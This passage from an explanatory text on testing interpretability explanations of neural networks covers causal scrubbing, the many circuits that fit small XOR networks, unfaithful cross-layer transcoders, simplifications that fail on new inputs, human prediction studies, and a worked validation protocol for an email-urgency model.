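Removing a part of the model can show that the part does something, but it can miss parts that have backups. Braun and colleagues showed that removing groups of parts chosen by an adversary helps, but this still tests which parts matter, not what they represent.

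Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced in 2022, tests both. Suppose an analyst thinks that the bank's "income" unit represents only whether income is above £30,000, that the "debts" unit represents only whether debts are below £10,000, and that "years in job" has no effect. The test goes as follows:

1. Draw the account as a diagram and match each step to a part of the model.
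2. Pick an applicant at random. Suppose Anna has a high income and low debts.
3. Replace Anna's "income" activation with that of another applicant whose income is above £30,000. Replace the "debts" activation with that of a third applicant whose debts are below £10,000. Take the "years in job" activation from anyone.
4. If the account also describes how a unit gets its value, make the same kind of replacement among the parts that feed it, and so on back to the input.
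5. Let the model finish its computation from this patchwork, and measure the loss on Anna's case. Repeat with many applicants.

If the "income" unit encodes only income, replacing one person's activation with that of someone who has the same income should hardly change the loss. The loss will rise if the unit also encodes postcode and the model had been making good use of it, because the replacement will sometimes come from someone in a poorer district.

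Replacing a part's activations with its activations from other inputs has an advantage over setting them to zero or to their average, because it keeps the values in their usual range and breaks only their link to the current input.

The score compares the loss after scrubbing with two reference points:

performance recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) ÷ (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the model's normal loss, and L_shuffled is its loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned. If these are 0.2 and 1.2, a scrubbed loss of 0.4 means the account recovers 80 per cent of the performance.

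Redwood Research tested its explanation of a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the explanation, two attention heads check whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and whether it starts with an opening one, while another head checks the nesting depth. The explanation scored 88 per cent when it specified how the model makes the first set of checks, 84 per cent when it specified the depth check instead, and 72 per cent when it specified both.

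A popular account of induction heads, which help a language model continue a sequence it has seen before, did worse on the test. The simple version recovered only 35 per cent, but the score rose to 86 per cent after the team allowed information to flow through more routes.

A higher score can come from claiming less. An account in which every detail of every part matters would permit no replacements, so it would score 100 per cent but explain nothing. Scores are comparable only between accounts that are about equally specific.

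Causal scrubbing can also pass a false account, because it can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. In Drori's opposite-gender prompts, "the first name is male" and "the second name is female" divide the examples the same way, so either label would pass. The test also has trouble with continuous quantities, because it swaps activations only between inputs that the account treats as identical. If an analyst thinks a unit represents exact income, the test can replace the unit's activation for Anna only with one from an applicant who has the same income. There will be few such applicants, so the test reveals little about the account.

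A few months after publication, one of its creators wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what the percentages meant. They proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps with a further task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. They later concluded that very faithful explanations were infeasible for anything beyond toy models, and that Redwood Research had been right to leave interpretability. Another researcher reported that published explanations of toy models trained on modular arithmetic held up quite well.

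### When several explanations pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations can pass the usual tests at once. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

A search of the network found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. On average, each could be consistently interpreted as a series of logic gates in about 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. A second search started from just two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. It found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to neurons so that intervening on a step always had the same effect as intervening on the matching neurons.

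The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate.

Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list two algorithms for another small XOR network that use the same pair of neurons, but one labels a neuron "A or B" where the other labels it "not (A or B)". Both describe the same computation with true and false swapped.

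Other differences are real, and an intervention can test for some of them. Suppose one neuron computes "at least one input is 1" and another computes "not both". The output neuron could return 1 only when both statements are true, or whenever they have the same truth value. These two rules agree on every input because the statements are never both false. But a researcher can create that combination by copying the first neuron's activation from the input (0, 0) and the second's from (1, 1). An output of 0 then means the neuron follows the first rule, and 1 means it follows the second.

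Nobody can list every circuit in a larger network, but a team can repeat its search from new starting points and with reworded prompts to rule out an account that depends on one lucky run. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which circuits changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts. If several circuits pass, the team should report all of them. Asking fewer questions can't reduce the number of explanations that fit, and may increase it.

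Repetition has a blind spot of its own, because a biased tool can give the same wrong answer every time.

### Models with known inner workings

Researchers can detect a biased tool by using it where the right answer is known. A good example is the transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output using a small number of readable features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and every later one. Researchers replace the MLPs with these features and trace circuits through them.

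*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a two-layer network with hand-set weights that outputs "true" when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines them.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but it had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four "true" inputs and produced the final answer directly. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the network computes the answer in one step. An intervention can reveal this mistake. Blocking the first layer's results from reaching the second stops the real network from computing the answer, even though the answer doesn't pass through that connection in the transcoder's circuit. Transcoders trained separately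 for each layer kept both steps.

The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because it is based on the length of each active feature's concatenated output vectors. If two features each write a vector of length 1, the total penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If one feature writes both vectors, the penalty is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41.

A lookup table is unusually easy for a network with 16 inputs, so the toy model shows that the error can happen but not how common it is. The error may also occur in real language models. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders spread them evenly. Nobody knows GPT-2's true circuits, so the uneven pattern could have another cause. Ordinary transcoders can also match a network's outputs using a different mechanism from the network's own, as a toy model on Anthropic's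 Transformer Circuits Thread shows with a network that needs only two neurons to compute an absolute value.

Tests on data with known features also show that an autoencoder can fit the data well while missing most of the features. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from features they had chosen, and three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

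With real models, a perfect match to the original may be built into the method. To study one prompt, researchers usually add a correction for whatever the cross-layer transcoder got wrong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the corrected version then reproduces the original exactly. Barez and colleagues report that when the transcoder's output replaces the activations completely, the most likely next token stays the same for only about half of prompts.

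### New kinds of input

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the second attention layer, as researchers often do to make a layer readable, by reducing each query and key from 32 numbers to as few as four.

On bracket patterns like those in training, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

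A simplification can also err by performing better than the original. In another simplification, the team made the attention head attend only to its highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original's roughly 75 per cent.

The team found a similar gap in larger models trained on Java code. The gap was largest for an attention head that helps the model repeat a word used earlier. Simplifying that head left 75 per cent of the model's correct predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61 per cent in programming languages it wasn't trained on. There was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, so a simplification that passes one test on new inputs may still fail another.

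One reason is that these methods keep the directions in which activations vary most, and a feature can matter without varying much. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. Two directions were enough to recover the easy feature perfectly, but recovering the hard one better than chance took at least four.

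Testing on new inputs can rule out explanations that merely fit the original examples. The most informative inputs are those for which rival explanations predict different results, such as Gao and colleagues' stray brackets.

### Asking people to predict the model

An explanation can pass all these tests and still be no use to anyone. Researchers can test whether it is useful by giving it to people and asking them to predict what the model will do with new inputs.

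How well someone can predict a model's outputs depends partly on the choice of inputs. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, someone who knows nothing about it can predict 90 per cent of its outputs by giving the right answer every time. If the researchers choose examples so that the model is wrong on half of them, the same strategy will score 50 per cent, and any score above that must come from knowing how the model errs.

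A fair test needs comparison groups. One group gets the explanation, another sees only examples of the model's decisions, and a third gets a plausible but false explanation. If all three do equally well, the explanation isn't helping.

Good predictions show that people can use an explanation, but not that the explanation is faithful, as the loan officer's mistake about postcodes showed. The questions should therefore also cover interventions, such as what would happen if the same applicant moved house. Ross and colleagues' slider task has a similar strength, because people had to control the model and not just recognise its outputs.

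Such tests are also practical only for small circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. Cutting a circuit down to that size can remove most of what it was meant to explain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted in 2025 had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means fully reproducing the model's behaviour on the task. A language model can judge far more explanations than people can, but its success doesn't show that a person would understand them.

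### A worked protocol

Suppose a company trains a weight-sparse language model to flag urgent customer emails. Its researchers use pruning to find a circuit of 40 nodes. They think some of these nodes detect deadline words such as "today" or "Friday", and others cancel the signal when the customer is in no hurry. They want support staff to be able to predict which urgent emails the model will miss.

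1. Before testing, the team writes down the account, its purpose and the results that would make them reject it. They set aside emails that nobody has used for training, pruning or interpretation.
2. They build a tiny model by hand that follows a known two-step rule, and run the same analysis on it. If the circuit they get back has only one step, they need a better tool before they go on.
3. They prune 20 untrained copies of the model. They also prune the trained model on a nonsense task, in which an email is "urgent" if the sender's surname begins with a letter from A to M. If the nonsense circuit needs 300 nodes for the same loss, the real circuit's 40 nodes mean something. If it needs 45, they don't.
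4. They train one dense model with the same loss and another with the same width, check that all three do equally well on urgent emails, and give each the same number of pruning runs. If the dense circuits are just as small and pass the remaining tests, the account may be true, but sparse training deserves no credit for it.
5. They prune the sparse model 20 more times, from new starting points and with reworded emails. If 12 circuits rely on deadline words and 8 on exclamation marks, the original account was partly luck.
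6. They use causal scrubbing, swapping the deadline nodes' activations between emails that the account treats alike, and let an adversary remove nodes outside the circuit. Suppose the account recovers 90 per cent of performance when it says only which nodes matter, but 40 per cent when it also says what they represent. The labels are then wrong or badly incomplete.
7. They write 50 new emails on which the deadline account and the exclamation-mark account disagree, or on which the deadline account predicts a mistake. The model should miss "Water is pouring into my cellar" and wrongly flag "Friday is my birthday". If it gets these right, it must be using something else.
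8. They ask three groups of staff to predict the model's decisions on the emails they set aside, choosing the emails so that the model is wrong on half. One group reads the account, one sees only past decisions, and one reads a false account. If the first group does no better than the others, the account has failed as an explanation for staff, even if it is faithful.

The results may well be mixed. Suppose the account passes every test except the email about the flooded cellar, which the model marks as urgent although the account predicts it won't. The account is then right about emails with deadlines but leaves out whatever the model uses to detect emergencies. It may be good enough to explain false alarms, but it fails to do what the team wanted, which was to let staff predict which urgent emails the model misses. If the researchers add an emergency detector to the account, they will need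 to write new test emails, because they used the cellar email to revise it.
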